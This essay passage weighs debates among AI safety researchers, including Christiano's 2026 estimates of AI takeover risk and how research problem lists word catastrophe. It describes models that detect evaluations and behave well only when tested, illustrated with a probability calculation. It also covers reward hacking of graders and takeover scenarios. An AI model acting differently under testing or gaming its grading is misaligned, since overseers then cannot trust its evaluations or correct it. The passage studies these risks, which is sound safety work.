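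Yudkowsky objects that some failures first appear when a system is already dangerously capable. For example, a system might behave well to deceive its developers only once it is capable enough to see the advantage. Researchers can try to provoke an imitation of this deception in a weaker system and train it away, but he expects this to produce a narrow fix that would fail in a superintelligence. The first serious failure could also kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the method and try again.

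A deceptive system would also weaken the experiments that Amodei's approach depends on. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 per cent of the situations it meets. Evaluators who run 300 tests have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing it at least once. But if the model recognises 99 per cent of tests as tests and behaves well in those, the dangerous behaviour appears in only 0.01 per cent of tests, and the chance of seeing it falls to about 3 per cent. The boat-racing agent could not hide its behaviour in this way because it could not tell that anyone was watching.

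In a November 2026 lecture, reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano said that AI systems can become aware that someone is testing them and already adjust to what they believe the evaluator wants. The behaviour appeared in systems that had not killed anyone, so researchers have had some chance to study it, as Amodei hoped. It also makes a good test result less reassuring, as Yudkowsky warned. They disagree about how many survivable failures will come before an irreversible one, and whether people will act on the warning.

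### Christiano's warning

Christiano, who had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* a decade earlier, spoke in Toronto at the Hinton Lectures, an annual series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton and held that year from 9 to 11 November (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures 2026*, 2026). According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he opened with the point he considered most important, that there is a high risk of AI systems taking over within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

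The mechanism he fears is recognisably one of the five problems from 2016. The journalist Shivaune Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that he worries training rewards models for getting high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The list's example of this problem was a robot that closed its eyes so as not to see dirt.

*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports this estimate from Paul Christiano, and adds that he wants AI laboratories to stop their work on better algorithms immediately. In an interview published the same week, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If the two estimates cover roughly the same period, together they imply that such a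 system, once built, would have about a 30 per cent chance of taking over. These are personal judgements, but he has unusual knowledge of the subject, having led alignment research at OpenAI and just joined the board of its foundation.

Patel reports from the same interview that Christiano thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will themselves work out a solution. One of the people who proposed studying reward hacking on toy problems therefore believes the work has real but temporary value. This partly concedes Yudkowsky's point, though Christiano bases his view on a decade of experiments.

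His warning shows that a person can use accident framing to explain the problem to others while still fearing something much worse. He was thinking about these dangers well before 2016, and evidently still had them in mind after writing about cleaning robots. His warning does not show how the list affected its readers.

Some specialists have become less worried for reasons unrelated to dilution. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI from between 40 and 50 per cent to between 5 and 8 per cent, even if alignment made no further progress. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he thought existing strategies would be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, which reports both cases, disagrees with their optimism, but both men knew the arguments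 for catastrophe thoroughly. A fall in concern is harmful only if the danger has not fallen too, so critics of the lists can't use it alone as proof of harm.

### How the lists word the worst case

The 2016 list mentioned superintelligence only to set it aside, and based its argument on accidents of any size. The 2021 list defined its subject by long-term and long-tail risks, but used the phrase "permanent catastrophes" only in an appendix. Neither list's argument required readers to accept that AI might end human life.

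Later lists named particular dangers more directly, but did not always name the worst outcome. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. Its headings include malicious use, severe economic disruption and new risks from language model agents. None of the 18 headings contains the word "catastrophe" or "extinction". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which an international group of researchers first issued in 2025, has a separate heading for assessing loss-of-control risk. Loss of control is close to what Christiano means by a takeover.

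Outside the lists, people now mostly write about catastrophe without euphemism. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement mentioned extinction, and newspapers now print Christiano's risk estimates in their headlines. A student who chooses a problem from a cautiously worded list in 2026 will almost certainly have heard why some people think the problem matters. The omission that Hendrycks considered necessary in 2021 therefore hides much less than it did, and there is less reason to repeat it in a new list.

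Open language about catastrophe does less to address the other three claims. A researcher who has read every warning can still choose Bob's problem over Alice's, because a publishable result is just as useful to a doctoral student who is worried about catastrophe. Funders and reviewers can change that by rewarding honest reports of failure on hard problems, but a list can help only if it includes problems without a suggested experiment.
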